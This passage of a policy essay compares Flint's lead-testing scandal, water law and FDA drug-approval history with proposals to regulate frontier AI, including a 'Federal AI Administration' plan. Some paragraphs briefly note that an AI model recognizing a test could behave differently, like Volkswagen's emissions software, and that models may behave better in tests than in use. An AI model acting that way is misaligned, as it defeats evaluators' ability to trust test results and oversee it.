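The middle row has two values because exactly a tenth of the samples are above the action level. A mathematician who helped Michigan Public took the midpoint between the 63rd and 64th results, which is 15.5. The federal formula takes the 63rd, which is 13, so a single deletion would have been enough to bring the result below the action level. Removing the 104 had the same effect as removing the 20, because the test depends only on how many samples are above that level.

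According to the American Statistical Association's *A Tale of One City Lesson*, the state said it deleted the 20 ppb sample because it came from a business and the 104 ppb sample because it came from a home with a water filter. The rule lets a state reject samples from the wrong kind of site, so excluding the business was reasonable. The filter was a much weaker reason, because filters lower lead readings. The home belonged to LeeAnne Walters, who had been complaining for months, and a later test there found 397 ppb. An EPA official had already written that high results had to count towards the 90th percentile. The state also applied its standards selectively, since many of the 69 samples it kept did not come from known high-risk homes. It denied altering the test to get below the action level.

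In August 2015 Edwards and his colleagues at Virginia Tech sent sampling kits to residents. In Ponce's (2025) comparison, 16.6 per cent of Virginia Tech's 271 samples were above 15 ppb, against 11.3 per cent of the original 71 official samples. People who suspected their water may have been keener to volunteer, which could explain some of the gap. Better evidence against the official test came after the city returned to Detroit's water. In the first half of 2016 officials sampled areas they had identified as high-risk and got a 90th percentile of 20 ppb, according to the City of Flint's *Flint Officials Taking Extra Steps to Inform Water Customers* (2016). This was almost twice the official reading from the year before, although the city was by then adding phosphate again.

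Flint's testing methods were not unusual. The Guardian reported in 2016 that at least 33 American cities had used testing practices that could conceal lead. The EPA has since barred water suppliers from telling residents to flush their taps before sampling, and the federal action level for lead will fall to 10 ppb in 2027. Michigan's environment department (EGLE) reported in a press release, *Flint water system marks ninth year of compliance* (2025), that Flint measured 3 ppb in the first half of 2025.

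### How badly the lead harmed Flint's children

Mona Hanna-Attisha, a Flint paediatrician, used hospital records to compare blood tests of children under five before and after the switch. The share with at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre, the federal threshold for concern at the time, rose from 2.4 to 4.9 per cent. In the neighbourhoods with the worst water it rose from 4.0 to 10.6 per cent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found a smaller increase, from 3.1 per cent before the switch to 5.0 per cent in the early months after it, and then a decline to 3.9 per cent while the city was still using the river.

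In 2018 Hernán Gómez, a medical toxicologist, and his colleagues compared these figures with those from earlier years. The average blood lead of Flint's young children had been 2.33 micrograms in 2006. It rose from 1.19 to 1.30 between 2014 and 2015, so even during the crisis it was little more than half its 2006 level. Gómez objected to calling the children "poisoned", though researchers have found no level of lead that is safe for a child. His figures may also understate the harm to some of them, because lead leaves the blood within weeks and doctors seldom test young infants, who drink a lot of tap water for their size if they are fed formula.

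The Virginia Tech researchers later revised their view. Sewage plants test their sludge for metals every month, and the lead in Flint's sludge tracked the lead in its tap water. In Undark (2020), they concluded that lead rose sharply for a few months and was then, on average, no higher than before the switch. Mother Jones' *A Brand New Look at Lead Contamination in Flint* (2019) dates the return to normal to October 2014. A normal city average can include homes with terrible water, such as Walters's, but the timing agrees with the federal blood tests.

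The sludge data suggest that the switch did less harm than it had seemed to, and that the official test was less reliable. Estimates published in Mother Jones put Flint's water above the action level from before the switch until mid-2016, yet the city's official 90th percentile was zero in 2011 and 6 ppb in 2014. The test was also irrelevant to the deadliest part of the crisis, an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in 2014 and 2015 that killed at least 12 people. Many researchers link the outbreak to low chlorine levels in the river water.

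### The case that the rules cost too much

*The gold plating of American water* (Works in Progress, 2026) is the magazine version of the essay on the 1970s water laws mentioned earlier. In it, Judge Glock (Judge is his first name) of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that federal regulators know how to make water cleaner but not when to stop. Households in large cities now pay about $1,300 a year for water and sewerage, and the price has more than doubled since the early 1980s after adjusting for inflation. The country has spent about $5 trillion fighting water pollution since 1970.

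His best example is New York's Croton supply, which was unfiltered when the EPA sued the city in 1997 to make it remove two parasites. The filtration plant opened in 2015 at a cost of $3.2 billion, more than double the original estimate. Reported infections with the parasites were higher after it opened, though only about a thousand were reported that year in a city of eight million. He also cites a 2009 rule on drinking water in aircraft, for which the EPA had no reports of illness and could not quantify the benefits. In 2024 the agency justified its limits on PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, by estimating annual benefits of $1,549.4 million and costs of $1,548.6 million, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

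Glock's underlying argument is that a city's tap water does not need a federal rule, though pollution that drifts into another state may. The people who drink the water get nearly all the benefit from cleaning it, pay nearly all the cost, and elect the officials in charge, so on this view they should decide. He notes that Cleveland's voters had approved $100 million to clean up their waters a year before the Cuyahoga River fire of 1969 helped persuade Congress to take over.

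Much of Glock's evidence concerns sewers and rivers, which come under a different law, the Clean Water Act of 1972. The EPA itself finds that costs exceed benefits under that law. It finds the opposite for most drinking-water rules, although according to a study Glock cites, the agency's own analyses do not support this. His account of Croton also leaves out Milwaukee, where one of the two parasites got through the city's filters in 1993, made about 400,000 people ill and killed dozens. New York was buying protection against a similar outbreak. The price may still have been too high, but a low number of infections in an ordinary year is little help in judging that.

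Olson cites a study that puts the benefits of reducing lead in tap water at more than 35 times the costs. The EPA estimated benefits of up to 13 times the costs for its 2024 rule, which requires suppliers to replace most lead pipes within about a decade. The water utilities' association is challenging that rule in court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *American Water Works Association v. EPA* (2025) summarizes a brief in which the business lobby supports the challenge, arguing that the EPA ignored the effects on much of the industry and claimed authority over pipes that suppliers do not control. The current administration has defended the lead rule, though it is trying to repeal several of the PFAS limits.

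Flint partly supports the argument for local control. The city council voted in March 2015 to return to Detroit's water, and the emergency manager overruled it. If the people drinking the water had been in charge, they would probably have stopped using river water months earlier. But Flint's residents also needed outside experts to find out what was in their water. More than 97 per cent of American water systems are small or very small, and Olson says many of them lack the expertise to run modern treatment. Voters cannot weigh costs against benefits if nobody has measured the hazard properly. The record supports a narrower complaint than Glock's, that the EPA has sometimes spent heavily on small risks while a cheap and valuable rule on lead went unenforced.

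### Water law as a pattern for AI

Senator Elizabeth Warren compared AI to water pollution in a Substack post on 2 November 2026, writing that the country doesn't let corporations dump chemicals in its water and say, "Gee, I hope nobody gets hurt" (Warren, 2026). She added that frontier models are already subject to the law and that Congress should do more to protect people. Her point is that a company should not release something dangerous and leave others to discover the damage, and the two cases are alike in that respect.

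The Clean Water Act requires factories to have permits for what they discharge, while the Safe Drinking Water Act puts its duties on water suppliers. Olson complains that households therefore pay to remove chemicals that manufacturers put in the water, and he wants Congress to make the manufacturers pay. Legislators face a similar choice over whether to put duties on the few companies that develop frontier AI models or on the many hospitals, banks and schools that use them. Warren's comparison supports putting the duty on developers, who know most about their models and can correct a fault once for everyone. But a permit lists particular substances and amounts, and she does not suggest an equivalent for a model.

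Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, made a different comparison in a 2023 PYMNTS interview, *Why Regulating AI Is Like Regulating Air or Water, Says UPenn Professor*. He said that AI, like air and water, is too varied for a single statute or agency. In his view, car-safety regulators should handle self-driving cars, for example, and governments have no equivalent of a seat belt that they could require in every AI tool.

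In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue against governing general-purpose AI with fixed limits and uniform tests, the main tool of water law. They say this tool works when the regulated things are fairly stable and cause a known set of problems for reasons that people understand. Lead in water meets those conditions, but a general-purpose model does not, because people use it for many different tasks and its developer keeps changing it. They accept fixed tests for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted braking system. For other uses they prefer management-based regulation, which requires a company to identify its own risks, write a plan to control them, keep records and submit to audits. They cite evidence that such rules have reduced toxic pollution and food poisoning.

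Coglianese and Crum do not discuss Flint, but it is a hard case for their proposal because the lead rule is already partly management-based. It required the city to have a working plan for controlling corrosion, and exceeding the action level would have triggered more duties. The city had no such plan, and the state accepted this. Coglianese and Crum say that a leash works only if someone keeps hold of it. In Flint, the state's regulators were supposed to do that, but instead they helped the city pass the test. A management rule for AI would need auditors who can see a company's raw records and who do not answer to anyone with a stake in a good result.

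A numerical limit also requires agreement on what to measure. Everyone in the Flint dispute agreed on what a part per billion of lead was and that less of it was better, so volunteers who sampled the water could prove the state wrong. AI has no common unit of harm. A score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge does not measure the risk of fraud or of a system acting beyond its instructions, much as Flint's lead results did not measure the risk of Legionnaires' disease. Regulators could still set limits for particular dangers that they can measure, provided they do not treat a pass as proof of general safety.

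Even a good unit can be gamed. Flint's officials could influence which homes they sampled, how residents drew the water and which results counted. An AI company that tests its own model can likewise choose the questions, the version and the number of attempts, and find reasons to discard bad runs. The obvious remedy is to have someone else choose the tests and to set the rules for excluding results before anyone sees them. A product can also behave differently when it is tested. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and made the cars run cleaner during them, and an AI model that recognizes a test could also change its behavior.

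Sludge data finally showed how much lead had been in Flint's water. The city had collected the data for another purpose, so nobody had a reason to tamper with it. Hospital records of injuries or insurers' claims might provide a similar check on AI companies' own tests. Outside testing like Flint's would be harder to do for AI. Any resident of Flint could fill a bottle at the kitchen tap, and researchers can similarly test a chatbot that is on sale. But they cannot examine a model that a company uses only internally unless the company or the law gives them access.

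The Act is also relevant to the dispute over whether federal AI law should preempt state law. It sets minimum federal standards and lets states adopt stricter ones, as several have. Massachusetts regulated perchlorate while the EPA delayed. Michigan cut its lead action level to 12 ppb in January 2025, according to Detroit Data's *Public Water Supply 90th Percentiles* (2025). Supporters of a single set of national AI rules can fairly answer that a water utility serves one area, whereas an AI developer would have to satisfy fifty states with the same model. But when the EPA was slow, stricter state rules were the only protection some people had.

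## Drug disasters and the proposal for an FDA for AI

American drug law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug before it is sold, whereas water law sets limits on something people already drink. Congress created the approval requirement in two stages, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a disaster. People who want an "FDA for AI" usually argue that Congress should act before an AI disaster happens.

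The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 dealt mainly with labels. Officials could take a product off sale if it was adulterated or its label was false, but nobody had to test a medicine before selling it, and penalties were light. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky describes Clark Stanley, who sold "snake oil" at travelling shows. Federal chemists tested his liniment in 1916 and found that it was mostly mineral oil, and he paid a $20 fine.

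### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 doctors widely prescribed sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, for strep throat. Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, made a liquid version by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. Salvador (2024) recounts in *Certified Safe* that the company checked the flavour, appearance and smell in its laboratory, then shipped 633 crates. A month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, an American Medical Association laboratory ran the first toxicity test on the product. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists, who recovered 234 gallons. By then the medicine had killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

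Selling an untested poison as a medicine was not in itself an offence. The FDA could act only because the label was false, since the word "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol and it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it.

Reformers in the Senate had been trying to replace the 1906 law since 1933, but manufacturers opposed them. The deaths ended the deadlock, and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency had only 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

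### Thalidomide

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill, and doctors in dozens of countries later prescribed it for morning sickness. In 1960 an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell it in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA. As a student she had helped study the solvent in Elixir Sulfanilamide in animals.

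Kelsey thought the company had inadequate evidence that thalidomide was safe. She knew of reports of nerve damage in people who had taken the drug for a long time, and in 1961 she also asked for proof that it would not harm a fetus. Each time the 60 days were running out, she told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the clock. She never formally rejected it. The company's representatives made dozens of visits, and according to Javorsky even some of her colleagues called her unreasonable. In late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, and Richardson-Merrell soon withdrew its application. At least 10,000 children worldwide were born with serious defects, many without arms or legs.

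Thalidomide did some harm in the United States too. The 1938 Act let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use without asking the FDA, and Richardson-Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than a thousand doctors. Salvador cites a count of 17 affected US births.

Senator Estes Kefauver began investigating the drug industry in 1959, mainly over its prices, and introduced a reform bill in 1961. The bill was in trouble until July 1962, when the Washington Post told Kelsey's story. Congress passed it that October. The Kefauver-Harris amendments required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe. They gave the FDA 180 days to decide and ended approval by default. Companies also had to get permission before testing a drug in people, obtain the patients' informed consent and report harmful effects.

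Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so an effectiveness rule would not have kept it off the market. That rule came from Kefauver's older complaint that patients were paying for useless drugs. Javorsky writes that Kelsey's work led to the amendments, but more accurately, her story saved a bill that had other aims. In both 1938 and 1962, a disaster won votes for a pending bill that already contained much of the final law's text. If the same happens with AI, the content of a law passed after a disaster will depend heavily on what legislators have already drafted.

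The two cases support premarket approval in different ways. The Elixir is the simpler case because a cheap, familiar toxicity test would have exposed the poison, but no law required one. Kelsey only suspected that thalidomide was unsafe. She could withhold approval because the company had to prove the drug safe, and harm in countries that had already sold it showed she was right. If every country had waited, someone would have had to run the right tests during the delay to discover the danger. Tests on common laboratory animals might have missed it, because rats and mice are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people are. Delaying the release of an AI model likewise helps only if somebody learns something during the delay.

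### How a drug gets approved

A new drug now goes through these steps:

1. **Laboratory work.** The company tests the compound in cells and animals to find a plausible dose and signs of toxicity.
2. **Permission to test in people.** It submits the results and a trial plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to object.
3. **Phase I.** A small group, usually of healthy volunteers, takes the drug so that researchers can check its basic toxicity.
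4. **Phase II.** Patients with the disease take it, typically a few hundred of them, to show whether it seems to work and at what dose.
5. **Phase III.** Larger trials, often with thousands of patients, compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment.
6. **Review.** The company submits all its data. FDA experts usually take six to ten months to weigh the benefits against the risks, and they can inspect the company's records and factories.
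7. **Labelling.** The FDA approves a label that states the drug's uses, doses and known risks, based on the trials.
8. **Monitoring and withdrawal.** The company reports harmful effects and may have to run further trials. The FDA can change the label or take the drug off the market.

Before a trial, the company and the FDA agree on its end points, the results that will count as success. For a cancer drug, the end point might be survival, or a surrogate such as tumour size, which doctors can measure sooner. A large trial also limits how common an undetected side effect is likely to be. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000. A rarer effect may appear only after approval, when many more people take the drug.

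The FDA has less control over companies after it approves their drugs, because they have the strongest reason to cooperate while they are waiting for permission to sell. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, cite a study of follow-up research that companies had promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

The power to refuse approval also produces information, because a company usually needs less proof to launch a product than a regulator needs to approve it, so a veto makes the company test more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug will earn its maker $500 million if it is safe and cost it $300 million in lawsuits if it is not, and that the company thinks it 70 per cent likely to be safe. Selling at once is worth $260 million on average (0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 300). A trial that would settle the question costs $100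 million, so testing first and selling only a safe drug is worth $250 million on average (0.7 × 500 − 100), and the company would skip the trial unless the regulator required it.

Without a rule requiring a trial, the company skips it and has a 30% chance of selling a harmful drug. If it can't sell the drug without a trial, it runs one, because $250 million is much better than zero. The rule costs the company $10 million on average, and everyone learns whether the drug is safe. The rule would also lead companies to drop drugs that could not earn back the cost of a trial, which is part of the case against strict approval.

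Carpenter and Ezell emphasize that the tests and the regulator's veto work together. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers of the largest models to report certain test results but did not make release depend on them. A company that regularly needs new approvals also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. Drug companies have this incentive because they make most of their profit from their newest products, and AI developers would have it too because they depend on frequent new releases.

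AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws its main lesson from the FDA's role in producing knowledge. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This gives the agency a little too much credit, since Carpenter and Ezell point out that its standards developed alongside pharmacology and statistics, and that cancer researchers did much to shape the system of trial phases. A regulator with veto power can make AI companies pay for tests, but someone still has to develop good tests.

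### Who would approve what, and when

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "an FDA for algorithms" in 2017. The idea reached a wider audience in May 2023, when the AI researcher Gary Marcus recommended an FDA-like system to a Senate subcommittee. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would create an agency to license the most capable models.

Salvador has worked out such a system in detail, borrowing more from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, than from the FDA. A Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy would cover any model that a company planned to train with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No model had passed that threshold when the plan appeared in August 2024.

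| Stage | What the company provides | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The amount of computing it plans to use | Decides whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | The design, a timetable, forecasts of the model's abilities, safety measures and site security | Allows or refuses training |
| Training | Test results from intermediate versions and a plan for the final tests | Writes the safety requirements and can pause training |
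| Showing compliance | Test results and an argument that the model meets each requirement | Repeats some tests and allows or refuses release |
| After release | Incident reports and new tests | Inspects, fines, or suspends the certificate |

The regulator would appoint a board of officials and independent machine-learning experts for most projects. Salvador wants approval before training mainly because a thief could steal a dangerous model before its release. The board could stop the work if a model did much better than forecast, for example by matching the best existing models a third of the way through training. It would also have full access to the finished model and could choose which experiments to repeat without telling the company. That would make it harder for the company to pick favourable results, as Flint's officials did with their water samples.

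The plan depends on the "certification basis", a list of requirements that a model must meet to be safe enough to release. The FAA's lists are exact. One rule requires an aircraft's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the agency added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. Salvador says the AI list should be comprehensive and just as testable, but does not supply one, because a sufficient list would probably be longer than the plan itself. The FAA can write such rules because engineers have spent a century learning how aircraft fail. Salvador's plan is convincing about where the approval decisions could go, but it does not specify what a company would have to prove.

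The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. After examining the comparison with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, it concludes that the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than general-purpose models. A regulator can check whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, much as it checks a drug against an end point, but it cannot list everything that people might do with a general-purpose model. For those models the institute would at least require clear documentation, including the training data, so that regulators can evaluate the products that other companies build on them. It suggests looking to financial regulation for ways to handle risks to a whole system.

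The institute also wants developers to prove that their products work, since no one can decide whether a risk is worth taking without knowing the benefit. Such proof would help most with products that one person uses on another. An employer who buys a hiring program may be satisfied with it while it wrongly rejects good applicants, who may not know it assessed them. Patients usually have a doctor with a duty to act in their interest, but job applicants have no equivalent.

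The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, draws on the FDA's treatment of medical devices as well as drugs. Stein and Dunlop admire how the agency stays involved throughout a product's life. It can approve a test plan before the test begins, inspect a company's data and systems, and collect reports of failures in a central registry. For AI, the institute would have regulators consider where a company will deploy a system, how competent its users are, and whether people can choose not to deal with it. Approval would then depend partly on the setting, which Salvador plays down by focusing on the model itself.

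Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, makes the broadest case for an FDA for AI. Developers of frontier systems would have to prove to an FDA-like agency that a system is safe before releasing it. The agency would have full access to the model and could audit the company, which would have to report problems that appeared later. Javorsky argues that the FDA made drug companies compete on quality and that America leads the world in biotechnology "precisely because of" the agency's incentives and safeguards. The first claim is plausible, since buyers can trust a product that has passed a demanding test. In making the second, Javorsky ignores public research funding and high American drug prices. Javorsky also concedes that the cost of approval shuts out many small companies.

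American law presents a separate obstacle. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that making companies seek approval for tools that generate speech resembles prior restraint (censorship before publication), which the Constitution almost always forbids. The AI Now Institute suggests that tying approval to a product's sale, rather than to its marketing as drug law does, might reduce this problem.

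### Where approval fits frontier models badly

Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a well-known history of the FDA. He and Ezell ask what conditions make drug approval possible and whether frontier AI meets them. They do not address whether the benefits of drug approval outweigh its drawbacks.

Drug approval works partly because the regulator can identify the product. A drug company registers a particular molecule, and each pill is nearly identical, so reports from thousands of patients are evidence about the same product. There is no agreed measure for deciding which AI models are risky enough to need approval. Developers and customers also keep changing a model after its release, by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples) or adding scaffolding (software that lets it use tools or work through a task in many steps). Either can change what the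 model can do. If one version causes harm, the regulator may not know how much the incident reveals about the others.

Another condition is a way to measure risk. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish two kinds of ignorance about AI. Under "Knightian uncertainty", named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the possible harms but cannot give them probabilities. Under "radical uncertainty", they cannot list all the possible harms. Testers then tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Banks went through stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none of the tests included a severe enough fall in house prices.

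The calculation with 3,000 patients works because patients in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later. An AI developer could ask a model a million questions and still not know the chance of a disaster, because a determined attacker will look for a question that the tests missed. Carpenter and Ezell add that a model may behave better in tests than in use.

AI risks can also spread beyond the user. A drug mainly endangers the person who takes it or, as with thalidomide, that person's child. An AI model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people who have never used it, possibly in countries whose regulators rejected it or never saw it. A shelved drug rarely hurts anyone, but a thief could copy an unreleased model and use it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that regulators may need to approve some training runs as well as releases, and that international agreement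 matters far more for AI than for medicines.

Finally, regulators have to see what companies are doing. Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, doctors and public registries, and insurers generally won't pay for an unapproved drug. AI developers can train and use a model inside the company, and much of their testing leaves no outside record. Other firms often deploy the models and may add or remove safeguards, but they usually lack the expertise and inside information to test the models properly.

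Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles, though they do not think either is necessarily permanent. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre owners could detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Regulators could start with some parts of the FDA's system, such as registering large models and collecting incident reports, and use the results to develop better tests. Drug regulation also grew in steps. In 1906, Congress gave officials power over drugs already on sale. It added safety review in 1938 and required proof of effectiveness in 1962. European countries, which long had weaker rules, later moved towards the American standard.

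They also acknowledge that the worst AI harms might be impossible to recover from, which is the main weakness of this gradual approach. Congress could learn from the Elixir because the deaths stopped once inspectors had collected the bottles. Someone who expects AI disasters on that scale can accept slow learning, but anyone who expects something much worse has reason to want an approval requirement before the tests are good enough. They would then have to explain how the regulator should decide what to approve.

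### An approved model that changes

Suppose that a regulator working under Salvador's plan approves a chatbot for the public and for businesses that pay for access. The approved version answers in text and cannot run programs. Three changes follow:

- The developer fine-tunes the model to block a newly discovered trick for getting dangerous instructions out of it.
- A health company fine-tunes a copy on medical records and sells it to clinics as an adviser.
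- Another firm leaves the model unaltered but connects it to a web browser, a bank account and software that runs computer code.

If the approved product is the model's weights, the first two changes create new products and the third does not. This distinction is a poor guide to danger because the first change probably makes the model safer, while the third lets it spend money and act on other people's computers.

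Under Salvador's plan, the developer would notify the regulator of the first kind of change and could keep the model on sale while repeating some of the tests, depending on how much had changed. Tools are harder to regulate because the plan covers "the model itself" and not the applications built on it. It tries to cover tools indirectly. Tests before release should take account of the scaffolding then available, later tests should use newer methods, and the certificate would list the conditions under which the company may deploy the model. The third firm's product would be legal only if those conditions allowed its tools. The regulator might still never hear of the product, since the developer may not know what its customers have connected to the model.

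The Elixir case suggests defining an AI product more broadly than the model's weights. Doctors already knew sulfanilamide was useful, and the new solvent killed people. The FDA therefore approves a finished medicine, including its ingredients, dose and label, rather than a molecule alone. An AI approval could likewise cover the weights together with the permitted tools, uses and safeguards. Doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for purposes the FDA never reviewed, though their professional duties and the risk of lawsuits limit the danger. The AI Now Institute observes that AI has few comparable checks.

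Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator treats a changed product as a variation on an old one. In 2017 the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX as an amended version of a design it had first certified in 1967. New flight-control software, which Boeing had made more powerful during development, contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Salvador praises the FAA's record of two deaths on American commercial flights since 2010, but that count excludes both crashes because they happened to foreign airlines.

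Regulators could avoid repeated applications by approving a range of changes in advance. Congress gave the FDA this option for medical devices in 2022, so a maker can update a device without applying again if the update follows a plan the agency has already approved. Under such a rule, the patched chatbot would keep its approval if the plan covered that kind of repair. The clinic's adviser would need its own medical tests, and the version with a bank account would need new approval unless the original tests had included similar tools.

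This works only while the developer controls access to the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with the skill can make all three changes privately, so before allowing publication the regulator would have to test the most dangerous version that others could plausibly build. Javorsky calls the difficulty of regulating open models "a bit of a red herring" because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier system. But fine-tuning a published model costs far less than training a new one, which means many more people could turn it into something the regulator never approved.

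## Slow drug approval and the case against an FDA for AI

Critics of the FDA argue that the approval rules of 1962 have harmed public health. They say some patients died waiting for useful medicines to be approved, and companies never developed other medicines because testing had become too expensive. Economists and pharmacologists made this case in the 1970s, and opponents of pre-release approval for AI now draw on it.

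### Peltzman's study of the 1962 law

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) tried to measure whether consumers had gained from the law. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year containing a compound never sold before between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970.

Something other than the law might have caused the fall, so Peltzman estimated how many drugs companies would have introduced without it. In his model, companies want to have a certain number of drug formulas on the market, which depends on how many prescriptions people fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year the companies close part of the gap between that number and the number they already have:

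new drugs this year = *k* × (formulas wanted − formulas already on the market)

He fitted the model to data from 1948 to 1962, which gave a *k* of about two-thirds, and then entered the later figures for prescriptions and spending. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

Losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if they were useless, and Senator Kefauver had believed that many new drugs were. Peltzman reasoned that if Kefauver was right, demand for new drugs should fall in the years after their launch as doctors found out which ones did not work. He found little difference between demand soon after launch and demand four years later, which suggested that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before 1962. According to *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Seidman's 1977 account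 of the dispute, Peltzman estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs but cost them $300–400 million in lost drugs and information, plus about $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. He put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5–10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

This famous result is about money rather than deaths, and the 1973 paper leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman covered in a longer study. According to Seidman, Peltzman thought the safest conclusion from that study was that the law had neither prevented much harm so far nor delayed any extraordinary advance. He still suspected that Americans would be better off accepting more risk of another thalidomide in return for faster access to major new drugs.

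FDA officials answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. They correctly pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, but his model already accounted for that. They also said that the number of important new drugs had been stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's idea of an important drug was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, objected that doctors often prescribe badly, so purchases are poor evidence of what a drug is worth. Peltzman had checked his result against expert ratings of drugs and reached the same conclusion.

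A more serious weakness is that he attributed everything his model could not explain after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law, and 15 years of data are not enough to separate the two effects. An economist on the staff of a later government review panel thought the evidence did not allow a firm judgement about the law's overall effect on consumers. The law probably did cause a large part of the fall, since proving that a drug works is expensive, but the figure of 25 drugs a year is much less certain than it looks.

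### The drug lag

William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the United States with Britain, whose rules he thought had been much closer to America's before 1962. American companies introduced 13 percent more new compounds than British ones in 1960–61, but about half as many in 1966–71. Wardell also reviewed the medical evidence on individual drugs and surveyed doctors in both countries. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its greater caution. Unlike Peltzman, who wanted Congress to repeal the 1962 amendments, Wardell wanted to keep approval but release drugs earlier to doctors and hospitals equipped to monitor them.

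Heart medicines were the clearest example. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Several of its staff told Seidman that one official had been able to block approvals, and that he distrusted drug companies and thought there were already enough drugs on the market. When Nelson demanded examples of valuable drugs Americans could not get, Peltzman named practolol and oxprenolol, two beta blockers sold in Britain. They suited some patients with asthma or heart failure who could not take propranolol, the beta blocker available in the United States.

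Practolol later turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The FDA's delay had therefore kept a useful drug from some patients while protecting others from its harms. The agency had not foreseen this danger, so the episode is little evidence of good judgement, but it shows why the number of drugs sold abroad and not yet approved in the United States is a poor measure of lives lost to delay.

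In 1973 an FDA official told the Senate that Americans were not missing any significant drug backed by adequate evidence. In September 1974 Richard Crout, head of the agency's drug bureau, withdrew that claim and called any lag in important drugs an inevitable result of the legal standards. At the same hearing Wardell testified that the FDA had improved markedly over the previous two and a half years. Congress had not changed the law during that time, so some of the lag must have come from how officials applied it.

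### COVID-19 tests in early 2020

A more recent complaint concerns the American shortage of COVID-19 tests in February 2020. On 4 February the health secretary made an emergency declaration that let the FDA authorize tests quickly, and the agency authorized one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) the same day. But the declaration also meant that hospital and university laboratories needed authorization for tests they had developed themselves, which the FDA had long let them use without review.

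Within days, state laboratories found that the CDC's kits gave unreliable results. The FDA waited until 29 February to let qualified laboratories use their own tests while they applied for authorization. South Korea had authorized its first commercial kit on 4 February and was testing thousands of people a day by the end of the month.

The CDC's faulty kits caused the original failure, but for about three weeks the FDA's rule kept other laboratories from making up for it. This case supports the critics better than most of the drug cases do, because tests were needed immediately and a wrong result was unlikely to kill anyone directly. The FDA also tried the opposite policy with antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection. In March it let companies sell them without authorization, but many were inaccurate, and in May the agency began requiring the companies to apply for authorization.

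COVID-19 vaccines came much faster. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study of the FDA, estimates that accelerated approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. The companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. They saved time mainly by overlapping steps they would normally do in sequence, including manufacturing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Approval can therefore be faster without lowering standards if someone is willing to pay for the speed.

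### Why officials seldom get the blame for delay

Patients injured by an approved drug can testify, and reporters can trace their injuries to a decision, but nobody can identify which patients a drug would have saved if it had gone on sale sooner. Those patients may have died without ever hearing of it. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market foundation, describes them as buried in an "invisible graveyard".

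Alexander Schmidt, the FDA's commissioner in the mid-1970s, said the agency could not find one congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals had been so frequent over ten years that his staff had not tried to count them. An official who wants to avoid trouble will therefore ask for another study before approving a drug.

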